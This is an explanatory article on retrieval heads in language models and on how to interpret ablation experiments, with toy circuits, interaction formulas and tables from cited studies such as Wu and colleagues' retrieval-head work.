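# Whether retrieval circuits in language models are redundant or highly specialised, and how to read ablation results

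## Retrieval heads, ablation and the disagreement

Language models can answer questions about text that appears only in their prompt, such as a phone number that a user pasted in a few pages earlier. Researchers have traced much of this ability, called in-context retrieval, to a small share of the models' attention heads, which they call retrieval heads. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Most of the causal evidence comes from ablation, in which an experimenter disables some heads, runs the model again and measures how much of the ability remains. Researchers disagree about whether the results show that retrieval depends on a highly specialised circuit (a group of components that together perform one function) with no backup, or that many heads share the work, so that a model can lose several of them and still retrieve.

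### What an attention head does

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers updates these vectors. Each attention layer contains multiple heads that work in parallel. Llama 2 7B, one of the models in the retrieval studies, has about a thousand heads.

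*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head as moving information in three steps. First, the head computes a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$, for each token up to the current one. This vector holds whatever the head can pass on about token $j$. Then the head forms a weighted sum of these vectors, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where $i$ is the current position. Finally, it multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the current token's vector.

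The weights $A_{ij}$ are the head's attention and are calculated separately. The head computes a query from the current token and a key from each available token, takes the dot product of the query with every key, and rescales the results so that they are positive and sum to one. A token whose key matches the query well gets a large weight. So one pair of matrices determines which tokens the head attends to, and another pair what it copies from them.

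The head adds its output to a vector called the residual stream. At any position, the stream equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added there. A later layer reads the stream by multiplying it by input matrices that pick up some directions and ignore others. A single head works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands, so two heads can write in different directions without interfering with each other. What they write stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

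This layout makes ablation easy to do but hard to interpret. The heads' outputs are added together, so an experimenter can remove one head's output without changing the other heads in that layer. But every later layer takes the sum as input, so its attention weights and outputs may change. Performance after an ablation therefore reflects both the loss of the head and any changes this causes in later layers.

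### A needle-in-a-haystack example

Many of the experiments use the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The model receives a long text (the haystack) containing one unrelated sentence (the needle), and then a question that only the needle answers. Haize Labs' *The Thorn in a HaizeStack Test for Long-Context Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the original version, in which the haystack is a collection of Paul Graham's essays and the needle is a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco, which is to eat a sandwich while sitting in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

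Suppose the prompt ends by asking for the best thing to do in San Francisco, and the model has so far produced "eat a". Earlier layers have written traces of the question and of those two words into the residual stream at the latest position. A retrieval head turns that stream into a query. Among the tens of thousands of keys in the prompt, the one at the needle's "sandwich" matches best, so it gets most of the head's attention weight. The value vector for "sandwich" passes through the output matrix into the stream at the current position. Later layers process it, the final matrix gives "sandwich" the highest score, and the model outputs the word. This account is simplified, because in a real model several heads may do the copying at once, and the match works only if earlier heads have already marked the needle's tokens with information about the surrounding text.

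Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), who named retrieval heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, tried to ensure that the model could answer only by using the prompt. They chose needles unrelated to the haystack and checked by hand that the model's training knowledge did not supply the answer. Without that check, a correct answer would prove little, since a model can say something plausible about San Francisco without reading the prompt.

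### The retrieval score

Wu and colleagues gave each head a retrieval score to find the heads that do the copying. For each token the model generated in its answer, they counted a head as copying it if the token belonged to the needle and the head's highest attention weight fell on that same token inside the needle. The score is the share of the needle's tokens that the head copied, $|g_h| / |k|$, where $g_h$ is the set of tokens the head copied and $k$ is the needle.

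If the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", with one token per word, and the model reproduces it in full, a head whose highest weight falls on the right word at nine of the ten steps scores 0.9. A head that does so only at "Dolores" and "Park" scores 0.2. A third head that puts 41% of its weight on the first token of the prompt at every step and 40% on the correct needle word would score zero because the score counts only the top position, even though the head may be passing on a good deal of information about the needle.

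Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model: three sets of needles, 20 context lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten insertion depths. They classed a head as a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. Between 3% and 6% of heads passed, depending on the model, and fewer than 1% scored above 0.5. A head can reach 0.1 by copying one token of every needle, or by copying one needle in ten in full and nothing from the rest. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, although the difference matters for redundancy.

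Other teams select retrieval heads differently, so the heads studied in one paper are not necessarily those studied in another, even in the same model. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, kept the same score but lowered the threshold to 0.05 for two of their three model families. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DYSCO*, used heads that an earlier study had picked by how much attention flows from the question to the relevant context.

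### What it means to ablate a head

The retrieval score measures where a head attends, but not what it writes or whether later layers use it. Ablation is meant to test this. In the simplest form, which Ma and Okazaki use, the experimenter sets the head's columns of the output matrix to zero. The head still computes its attention but adds nothing to the residual stream. Some experimenters substitute an average output instead of zero. Experimenters don't retrain the model afterwards, so it can't learn to compensate for the missing output.

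An ablation curve extends this to many heads. The experimenter ranks the heads, for instance by retrieval score, removes them in that order a few at a time, tests the model after each removal, and plots performance against the number removed. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, does this with 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 heads and calls the result a dose-response curve, the pharmacological term for a plot of effect against dose. The study also removes equal numbers of random heads, because removing thirty heads may do some harm to any model, whichever heads they are.

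*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) makes that comparison stricter. Its control removes as many heads from each layer as the targeted removal does, chosen at random from outside the retrieval heads, and repeats this three times. The effect of the retrieval heads is the average score after the random removals minus the score after the targeted one. If a model averages 90% after the random removals and scores 40% after the targeted one, the effect is 50 points, even if the intact model scored 97%.

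An experimenter can also remove one head at a time, putting each back before removing the next. This tests whether the model can do without that head while it still has all the others, whereas a cumulative curve tests whether it can do without a whole set. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of the method, explain why the two can disagree. If two heads do the same thing, removing either one has little effect and makes it look unimportant, while removing both has a large effect.

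### Three claims in one phrase

"Highly specialised" combines three claims about a circuit, and each needs its own evidence. The circuit is sparse if only a small share of the model's components carry out the function. It is specific if removing those components harms that function but leaves others intact. It is not redundant if no other component in the model can compensate for their loss.

Imagine a model with a thousand heads in which only two, A and B, copy from the prompt, and either can copy a whole needle alone. The model finds 100 needles out of 100 when it is intact, and still finds all 100 when either head is removed. With both removed, it finds none, but it answers trivia questions as well as before. This circuit is sparse, since it consists of two heads in a thousand, and specific, since removing it doesn't affect trivia answers. It is also redundant, because either head can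 fully replace the other. An experimenter who only removed single heads would conclude that neither matters, while one who only removed the pair would see retrieval collapse and might well report that the circuit has no backup.

Retrieval can also be sparse and non-redundant without being specific. This would be true if a single irreplaceable head both copied from the prompt and kept brackets balanced. To test specificity, an experimenter needs a second task that does not depend on retrieving information from the prompt. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) therefore removes retrieval heads and asks the model questions such as which country Paris belongs to. It combines the effects on retrieval and on recall of learned facts into a dissociation score, which reaches 1 when retrieval is lost entirely and recall is unharmed.

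Redundancy is the hardest of the three to pin down, partly because it depends on whether the experimenter measures the model's answer or the size of that answer's lead. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines a different kind of head, which favours an answer the model remembers from training over what an image shows. Removing all 21 such heads from Qwen-VL 7B changed its answer on a set of examples, and on 85.5% of those examples, removing any single head was not enough to change it. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. The study treats the share of examples that no single removal changed as a measure of redundancy. Even when the answer stayed the same, though, removing one head shrank the favoured answer's lead. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that other parts of the model replaced the lost contribution, because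 the remaining heads may have had enough between them to keep that answer ahead.

### Heads and kinds of layer

So far, the possible backups for an attention head have been other heads, but some models also contain other kinds of layers that might take over its work. A state-space layer carries a fixed-size memory forward through the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. Hybrid models combine attention layers with state-space or other recurrent layers. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) asked whether the two kinds of layers learn overlapping abilities or divide the work strictly between them.

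A hybrid model could have many interchangeable attention heads and still have no substitute for attention itself. Michalak and Abreu conclude that the state-space layers in their models cannot take over retrieval when attention is removed. They also find that a minority of the attention heads is enough for retrieval, which leaves open whether the other heads contribute nothing or serve as spares.

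Other layers can contribute to retrieval even if they can't substitute for attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) studies hybrids whose recurrent layers use linear attention, a variant that takes less compute and has a fixed-size memory. It finds that retrieval needs those layers too, because they help determine which entry the ordinary attention layers pick out. If both kinds of layer are necessary, they divide the work rather than back each other up, and the claim that retrieval depends on ordinary attention alone is also too strong.

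### Who reads the evidence which way

Researchers mostly agree that retrieval heads are sparse, at least in transformers. They disagree mainly about the third claim, and about how much one can infer about it from an ablation curve.

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) infer a small, specialised set of heads when performance falls sharply after a few removals, and overlapping heads that share the function when it falls slowly. They therefore call retrieval specialised in transformers and redundant in state-space models. They also object to treating each retrieval head as individually responsible for retrieval. In their account, a gather head first condenses each segment of the text into its last token, and an aggregate head in a later layer picks out the relevant summary, so losing either head can make retrieval fail.

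*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) also argues that retrieval heads are irreplaceable, but for a set of heads that changes as the model generates its answer. It identifies the heads retrieving at one step of the answer, masks them, and has the model generate that token again. Masking an equal number of heads from a fixed overall ranking does less harm, and the paper concludes that the heads active at a given step are irreplaceable. The comparison shows that these heads matter more at that step than those from the fixed ranking, but whether other heads can replace them depends on how much retrieval remains after masking.

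Kadem and Zheng see both specialisation and redundancy in the older literature on head removal, and regard the redundancy as useful because it lets a model keep working when parts of it fail. Wu and colleagues describe retrieval heads as few and causally necessary, which suggests specialisation, but they also write that the heads "complement one another", because a model that has lost some of them can still retrieve part of the needle. The phrase could mean that the remaining heads take over the work of the lost ones. It could equally mean that each head retrieves a different part of the needle, in which case the remaining heads cannot recover the missing parts and the heads are not redundant.

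## What the shape of an ablation curve can and cannot show

Bick, Xing and Gu's rule is that a sharp fall means specialised heads and a slow fall means overlapping ones. A simple way to check it is to apply it to imaginary circuits whose wiring is known. In the circuits below, the intact model answers every prompt correctly, each head either works fully or is gone, and the rest of the model does not adapt when a head is removed. If the rule fails under these conditions, it is no more reliable in a real model, which is messier.

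### Four small circuits

Suppose retrieval needs two heads in series, such as a gather head and an aggregate head. Removing either head drops accuracy from 100% to 0%. The rule is correct here because neither head has a backup.

Now suppose that five heads each copy the whole needle and that any one of them is enough. Removing up to four heads leaves accuracy at 100%, and removing the fifth drops it to 0%. This curve also falls suddenly, even though the circuit is as redundant as a circuit of five heads can be.

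Heads can also share work by each adding evidence for an answer. Suppose ten heads each contribute one unit of evidence for the right answer, and the model answers correctly when the total exceeds what the prompt requires. A prompt full of sentences that resemble the needle might require more than a prompt with none. If every prompt requires 6.5 units, the model succeeds with seven heads and fails with six, so accuracy collapses at the fourth removal. If the requirement instead varies evenly from 0 to 10 units across prompts, the model fails on another tenth of the prompts with each removal, and accuracy falls in a straight line. The same heads can therefore produce either curve, depending on the prompts.

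Finally, suppose each of ten heads serves a different tenth of the prompts and contributes nothing to the rest. One retrieves names, another dates, and so on. Accuracy again falls by ten points per removal. This circuit has no redundancy, since no prompt has a second head that can retrieve its answer.

| Circuit | Intact | 1 head removed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Can the circuit spare a head? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
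| Two heads in series | 100% | 0% | 0% | – | – | – | No |
| Five interchangeable heads | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | Yes, any four |
| Ten additive heads, every prompt needs more than 6.5 units | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes, any three |
| Ten additive heads, needs vary from 0 to 10 units | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | On the less demanding prompts |
| Ten heads, each serving its own tenth of prompts | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | No |

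The steepness of an ablation curve therefore does not show on its own whether a circuit is redundant. A sharp drop can occur in a circuit with no backup components or in one with four. Heads that combine their evidence can produce a straight line, but so can heads that operate independently.

The two cases that produce straight lines differ in which prompts fail. Suppose the experimenter removes one head, records the failures, puts the head back and removes another. If the heads pool their evidence, the most demanding tenth of the prompts fails both times. If each head handles its own set of prompts, a different tenth fails each time. Averaging over prompts discards this information, which the experimenter has already recorded.

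### Where the cliff falls

The position of a sharp drop in an ablation curve is more informative than its steepness. If performance collapses when the first head is removed, the model could not do without that head. A collapse that comes only at the fifth removal shows that the model could do without the first four heads together.

If retrieval survives the removal of four heads and fails at the fifth, the five heads may be interchangeable, or the experimenter's ranking may have put four idle heads ahead of a single essential one. Removing the heads in reverse order distinguishes these cases, because retrieval then fails at the first removal if one head is essential and only at the fifth if the heads are interchangeable.

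The size of the steps matters too. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* starts its curve at five heads removed. Accuracy would fall from 100% to 0% at that first point whether the model relied on five interchangeable heads or on two heads in series. Steps that grow along the curve create a similar problem at the far end. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied models that count records scattered through a long text by listing them one at a time. They removed 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B, starting with those that attended most strongly to the next record. The model still found the next record in at least nine of ten cases with 64 heads removed, but in only four of ten with 128 removed. This could equally be a steady decline over the 64 heads in between, although it looks sudden on a curve where the number of heads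 doubles at each step. Ten cases are also too few to settle much.

An experimenter can also start with the circuit disabled and restore heads one at a time. Restoring one of two heads in series achieves nothing, because the other is still missing, whereas restoring any one of five interchangeable heads brings retrieval back completely. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the same contrast with logic gates. Components form an AND gate if the next component needs all of them, an OR gate if any one will do, and an ADDER gate if their effects sum. They show that removal finds every part of an AND gate but can miss parts of an OR gate, and that the reverse is true of restoration. Both methods find ADDER gates.

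A sparse circuit may still have backups elsewhere in the model. Most methods for finding circuits rely on removal, and researchers usually want the smallest set of components that reproduces the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues point out that such a set needs only one branch of each OR gate, so a search can return a small circuit because it has left out the backups. In their experiments on language models, OR gates typically joined several backup paths for one function, while AND gates often joined paths with different functions that the model needed together.

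### Removing heads in pairs

In principle, an experimenter could find every backup by removing heads in all possible combinations. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, however, and far more groups of three. In practice the experimenter picks a few candidates and compares the damage from removing them together with the damage from removing each alone:

$$I(A,B) = \text{loss}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{loss}(A) - \text{loss}(B)$$

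Here the loss is the drop in accuracy, from 0 for no drop to 1 for a drop from 100% to zero. If heads A and B work in parallel and either is enough for retrieval, each single loss is 0 and the joint loss is 1, so $I = 1 - 0 - 0 = +1$. If they work in series, removing either one ends retrieval and removing both adds no further loss, so $I = 1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. If each head is needed for a different tenth of the prompts, $I = 0.2 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 0$. A positive value suggests that either head can compensate for the removal of the other, while a negative value means that the two single losses count some of the same damage twice.

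*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, applies the same subtraction to attention heads and selected units in the feed-forward (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, but it interprets a negative value as a sign of redundancy. Its reasoning is that removing overlapping components together does less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Its one clear result is for AlphaMed-8B, where the joint effect was 1.806 below the sum. By the reasoning above, this could instead mean that the heads and the feed-forward units lie on the same path and the model needs both, so the overlap does not show that one can replace the other.

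The study also divides the interaction by the expected sum, but warns that this ratio is unstable. The largest ratio in its results, 0.678, comes from dividing an interaction of 0.122 by an expected sum of 0.180. AlphaMed-8B had by far the largest interaction, but its ratio was only −0.237.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports another negative case. It separately removes five induction heads (heads that look for an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token after it), the rest of their group, and the whole group. In four models, the two partial losses add up to well over the loss from removing the whole group. The heads may work in series, but the negative value could also arise because the loss has a ceiling. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the whole group destroyed 97.1% of the ability, so any two parts that each destroyed more than half of the ability would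 give a negative value, however they were wired.

A claim that heads can substitute for one another must also be consistent with the effect of removing each head alone. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which looks for the heads behind sycophancy, compares the effect of removing heads jointly to the sum of their individual effects, and describes three heads as backups that can substitute for one another. Two of the three are also the most influential heads in their layer when removed alone. These two have partial substitutes at most, because removing only a head with a complete substitute would have no visible effect.

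The test can also miss redundancy entirely. If five heads are interchangeable, removing any two of them doesn't reduce performance, so every pair scores zero, the same as heads that have nothing in common. The test detects the redundancy only when the two groups being compared together contain all five heads, such as a group of three and a group of two.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how two groups of heads interact in the language model GPT-2 small. The model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. Earlier researchers had identified three main heads that write the correct name and eight backups. The logit margin is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one, and it averaged 2.57 in the intact model. Removing the three main heads lowered it by 0.28, removing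 the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, and removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30. The interaction between the two groups is $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = +0.72$, so more than half of the joint drop appears only when both groups are removed. Random sets of the same size showed roughly additive effects.

Attention heads can also interact with feed-forward layers. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) computes the same quantity for a head and a feed-forward layer in three test cases on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and describes the results as non-negligible. Summing single-component losses is therefore a poor way to predict the effect of a larger ablation.

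### Ceilings and floors

A ceiling effect occurs when a model does so well on a test that it can lose some of its ability without losing any marks. A floor effect occurs when it does so badly that there are few marks left to lose. Both can distort the pair test, as the ten additive heads show. Removing two of them always removes two units of evidence, exactly the sum of the single losses, so measured in evidence the interaction is zero. Measured in correct answers, it depends on the prompt:

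- A prompt that needs 8.5 units survives either single removal but not both, so $I = +1$ and the heads look like backups for each other.
- A prompt that needs 9.5 units fails after either removal and cannot fail twice, so $I = -1$ and the heads look as if they work in series.
- A prompt that needs 5 units survives everything, so $I = 0$.

If needs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the first two cases are equally common and cancel out, so the average is zero. Heads that each serve their own prompts also give an average of zero. The pair test, when applied to average accuracy, therefore distinguishes the two circuits no better than the curve does.

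Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, ran into a ceiling effect in a real model. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), a common way of encoding word order, rotate different dimensions of a head's queries and keys at different speeds. To find out which dimensions retrieval depends on, Bayram took the 30 top-scoring retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B and zeroed 16 of the 128 dimensions in one head at a time. The intact model found every needle at 4,096 tokens, and it still did so whichever dimensions were zeroed. Bayram's explanation is that one head has too little influence to use up the model's margin for error, so the result does not show that the dimensions are irrelevant.

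Intervening on all 30 heads together supports this. Zeroing the 16 slowest-rotating dimensions in every head lowered accuracy to 88.5%, while zeroing 16 random dimensions left it at 100%. Zeroing the 32 slowest lowered it to 17.5%, compared with 98% for 32 random ones. The number of heads mattered just as much. In Qwen2.5-14B, Bayram compared the damage from zeroing the slowest and the fastest dimensions. The gap was 4.5 points with 30 of the 101 retrieval heads, 58.5 points with 51, and 97.5 points with all of them. An experimenter who tested only 30 heads could easily have reported that the slow dimensions hardly matter.

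Bayram infers that the relevant information is stored redundantly across a band of slow dimensions. That may be right, but when every prompt has a similar requirement, the additive heads also produce a curve that stays nearly flat and then drops, even though nothing in that circuit replaces a lost unit.

The counting study by Shan and colleagues shows the opposite problem. In two additional tasks, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B had to name the record at a given position in the text or count the records in one category, without writing out any reasoning first. The intact models were right only 13% to 29% of the time. Removing the heads that attended broadly to the records lowered accuracy at some points on the curve, but the difference from removing random heads was weak and inconsistent. Shan and colleagues note that accuracy had little room to fall from such low baselines. If a model starts at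 13%, even an ablation that eliminates retrieval can lower its accuracy by no more than 13 points. The weak effect is therefore poor evidence either that other heads took over or that the removed heads were unimportant.

One remedy is to score only the prompts that the intact model answers correctly. In an easier version of the task, with at most five records to count, Qwen answered 87 of 100 prompts correctly. Removing 32 heads made 67.5% of those answers wrong, compared with 8.8% when random heads from the same layers were removed. The random control is needed because Qwen may have only narrowly favoured some of the correct answers, and almost any disturbance would overturn those.

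### Exact answers and single tokens

The scoring rule alone can create a cliff. Suppose the needle is ten tokens long and the model copies each token correctly with a probability of 95%, independently. It then gets all ten right with a probability of $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Scoring each token separately shows a loss of five points, while scoring only exact matches shows a loss of about forty.

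If successive removals lower the success rate per token to 90%, 80% and 70%, exact recall falls to 35%, 11% and 3%. The same removals produce a straight line in one measure and a steep drop in the other, so the difference in shape comes from the choice of measure, not the circuit.

These figures assume that tokens fail independently, which may not be true. With the same token score of 95%, exact recall would also be 95% if the model always either copied the whole needle correctly or missed it altogether. It would fall to 50% if the errors were spread out so that no answer had more than one wrong token. Exact recall can therefore be anywhere from 50% to 95% for the same token score, and an experimenter has to report both measures to show which case applies.

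Bayram scored a five-character code by exact match and acknowledges that the results of removing whole heads are "near-binary by construction". Exact-match scoring also affects the dimension experiment. If the characters failed independently, the fall from 88.5% to 17.5% would correspond to a fall in per-character accuracy from about 98% to 71%. That is still substantial, but it looks much less like the loss of an entire mechanism.

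Errors compound in the same way over longer tasks. If a model must retrieve $N$ records and each attempt fails independently with probability $\gamma$, it retrieves them all with probability $(1-\gamma)^N$. Shan and colleagues fitted this formula, with an allowance for failures unrelated to $N$, to the median accuracy of twelve groups of intact models that reasoned before answering. The fitted formula predicted accuracy for values of $N$ left out of the fit with an $R^2$ of 0.92, but they stress that a good fit does not prove the errors are independent.

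Two measures of the same ablation can suggest opposite conclusions about whether heads are essential, even when errors have no chance to compound. When Shan and colleagues removed 64 heads from Qwen, the model still named the next record in at least nine of ten cases, but it never gave the correct final count. Removing heads at random left the final count correct in 86.7% of cases. Each trial began with only one record left to find, so a build-up of small retrieval errors cannot explain the difference. The heads stayed disabled while the model wrote the rest of its response, and Shan and colleagues caution that this may have disrupted more than retrieval.

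### Why margins show more than accuracy

Unlike accuracy, the logit margin can register damage before the answer changes, and further damage afterwards.

If every prompt requires 6.5 units of evidence from the ten additive heads, the margin (total evidence minus the requirement) starts at 3.5 and falls to 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and then −0.5 as we remove heads one at a time. Accuracy stays at 100% for three removals and collapses at the fourth, but the margin falls by one unit every time, so the heads contribute equally and none makes up for the loss of another. With five fully interchangeable heads, the margin would stay level until we removed the last one. Margins also distinguish the two circuits whose accuracy falls in a straight line. Removing a head lowers the margin on every prompt if the heads pool evidence, but only on that head's own prompts if each head serves different ones.

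The GPT-2 experiment illustrates how an ablation can weaken a model's preference for the correct answer without changing the answer it gives. When Gong and colleagues removed all eleven heads, the average margin in favour of the correct name fell from 2.57 to about 1.27. Between the two names alone, those margins correspond to probabilities of 93% and 78% for the correct one, so on a prompt with these average values the model would give the same answer before and after. Gong and colleagues also weakened the three main heads in steps of a quarter. The margin declined at each step, from 2.583 to 2.502, 2.441, 2.398 and 2.357, a trend that could easily go unnoticed in a count of correct answers.

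Margins have their own drawbacks. They depend on which competing token the experimenter chooses. A longer answer needs a separate margin for each token, usually with the correct earlier tokens supplied, so one mistake cannot cause the next as it would in normal use. The model also rescales the residual stream before computing its final scores, so the contributions of individual heads do not add up exactly. Finally, a small drop in the margin does not prove that the removed heads contributed little. In GPT-2, the drop of 0.28 was small because the backup heads increased their contribution once the main heads were gone.

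## The gradual decline when ranked retrieval heads are removed

Wu and colleagues (preprint 2024, ICLR 2025) provide the standard example of a gradual ablation curve. When they removed retrieval heads in order of rank, their models kept a good part of their retrieval ability until several dozen heads had been masked.

The models are old by now, all dating from 2023 or early 2024. The main curve covers Llama-2-7B-80K (Llama 2 7B with extra training on long texts), Mixtral-8x7B and Yi-6B. The question answering and reasoning results come from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

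### Masking the top K heads

After ranking the heads by retrieval score, Wu and colleagues built additional needles for the ablation. If they had reused the needles from the ranking, they might only have shown that the heads that copied those sentences were needed to retrieve them. They masked the top K heads, for K = 2, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 50 and 100, and compared the result with masking K random heads. They scored each answer by how much of the needle it contained, which is more forgiving than requiring an exact match and should make the curve smoother.

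Llama-2-7B-80K scored 63.6 on contexts of up to 100,000 tokens with its top 20 retrieval heads masked, compared with 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. Performance dropped below 50% only when about 50 retrieval heads were masked, roughly 5% of all heads. The tested numbers of masked heads are spaced further apart as they increase, so a sudden drop between 30 and 50 heads would look gradual.

Llama-2-7B-80K has fewer than 50 retrieval heads. Ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head* (2024), a copy of the notes that accompany the code, lists average scores for the model's ten strongest heads: 0.94, 0.92, 0.80, 0.62, 0.61, 0.56, 0.46, 0.44, 0.42 and 0.40. Six of them exceed 0.5, which is 0.6% of the model's 1,024 heads. Wu and colleagues report this 0.6% separately from another band of 2.6%. A caption in their paper says that heads in both bands retrieve more than half the time, but given the released scores,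 the 2.6% must be heads that score between 0.1 and 0.5. About 33 heads therefore pass 0.1, the paper's threshold for a retrieval head, so at K = 100 about two-thirds of the masked heads are not retrieval heads.

Masking 100 heads in Llama-2-7B-80K, about 10% of the total, probably damages more than retrieval. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) masked the top 1%, 5% and 10% of image-retrieval heads in a model that reads documents containing both text and images. The model kept considerable retrieval ability at 1%, but at 10% it produced many more repetitive outputs, which the paper interprets as a sign that the ablation had reached heads not specific to retrieval. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples with 100 retrieval heads masked, a paraphrase of a sentence about a forest reads "murmurous shapes say colossal tales", whereas the paraphrase with 100 random heads masked is fluent and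 mostly accurate, although they say that masking retrieval heads makes a model less factual but leaves it fluent.

How the code masks a head may matter too. According to the notes, it masks the head's attention matrix or, when it uses the faster FlashAttention routine, the head's query. If masking the query means setting it to zero, every key gets the same dot product and the head attends evenly to all available tokens. It would then still write the average of their value vectors into the residual stream, rather than nothing.

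A detail of the needle tests may also have affected the ranking. In *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*, Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos (2025) noticed that the code inserts each needle together with the special token that normally marks the start of a text, which the original paper does not mention. They scored the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without this marker. Removing it reduced the number of heads above the 0.1 threshold from 42 to 34. The top head's score barely changed (from 0.899 to 0.895), but the third-ranked head's score fell from 0.531 to 0.452 and it dropped a rank. Singha Roy and colleagues suspect that some heads find the marker rather than the answer. Such heads would take up places in the ranking without copying the answer, and masking them could make the decline look more gradual than it is.

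Other tasks don't always show a gradual decline. *DeCoRe* (2024) masked retrieval heads on two open-book question-answering tests, where the model answers from a supplied passage, and most of the loss came with the first ten heads. Masking random heads did less damage, but the damage grew more evenly. The score therefore correlated less strongly with the number of masked heads for retrieval heads (−0.86 and −0.64 on the two tests) than for random ones (−0.97 and −0.94). These correlations measure how closely the points follow a straight line rather than how far the score falls.

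### From incomplete answers to invented ones

As Wu and colleagues masked more heads, the model's mistakes changed. At first it left out parts of the needle. For instance, its answer included Dolores Park on a sunny day but not the sandwich. Later it invented answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. They also describe a third error, in which the model retrieves an irrelevant passage from the haystack. This occurred even without masking, when retrieval heads attended to the wrong place.

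When Wu and colleagues masked heads with scores above 0.4 (the nine or ten strongest in Llama-2-7B-80K), answers typically started to become incomplete. The remaining weaker heads could find only part of the needle, so they were at best partial substitutes for the strong ones.

When the model invented an answer, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, as attention heads often do when no other token is relevant. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that inactive retrieval heads explain the invention. But part of this link follows from their definition of an active head. When the model writes "Golden Gate Bridge", it outputs no needle tokens, so no head can count as active, wherever it attends. The attention to the first token is more informative because it does not depend on what the model wrote.

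### Question answering and reasoning

To test a more realistic task, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions and answers about recent news articles that Mistral-7B-Instruct could not have seen in training. They scored Mistral's answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the expected answer. They also tested school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions that require combining several facts (MuSiQue). On these three, the model either answered directly or wrote out its reasoning first (chain of thought).

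| Test | No heads masked | 50 retrieval heads | 100 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions (F1) | 55.7 | 47.5 | 32.3 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| MMLU, with reasoning | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
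| MuSiQue, with reasoning (F1) | 11.4 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 14.2 | 11.3 |
| MuSiQue, answer only (F1) | 17.2 | 16.0 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 12.5 |

On the news questions, Wu and colleagues report reductions of "9.2% and 23.1%". These are the differences in F1 points between masking random heads and masking retrieval heads (56.7 − 47.5 and 55.4 − 32.3). Compared with the intact model, masking retrieval heads lowers F1 by 8.2 and 23.4 points, or 15% and 42% of the intact model's score.

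Masking the second fifty heads lowered the model's performance by 15.2 points, almost twice as much as masking the first fifty, although the second fifty rank lower and most of them fall below the retrieval threshold. One possible reason is that they were backups that mattered only after the stronger heads were gone. They may also do work that is needed to answer questions but not to copy a needle, in which case the retrieval score would rank them too low. The number of masked heads alone can't explain the loss, since masking 100 random heads lowered performance by only 0.3 points.

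Random masking did far more harm when the model had to reason. On GSM8K, it lowered the score by 10.7 points with 50 heads and 23.8 with 100, while masking retrieval heads lowered it by 23.0 and 43.1. Random heads therefore also contribute to performance. If masking retrieval heads causes the same general damage, only about half of the loss is specific to them (12.3 points with 50 heads and 19.3 with 100). In a separate test by Singha Roy and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked to answer yes or no to whether it was sure of its answer. Masking 50 random heads produced 15 incoherent replies in 400, while masking the top 50 retrieval heads produced none.

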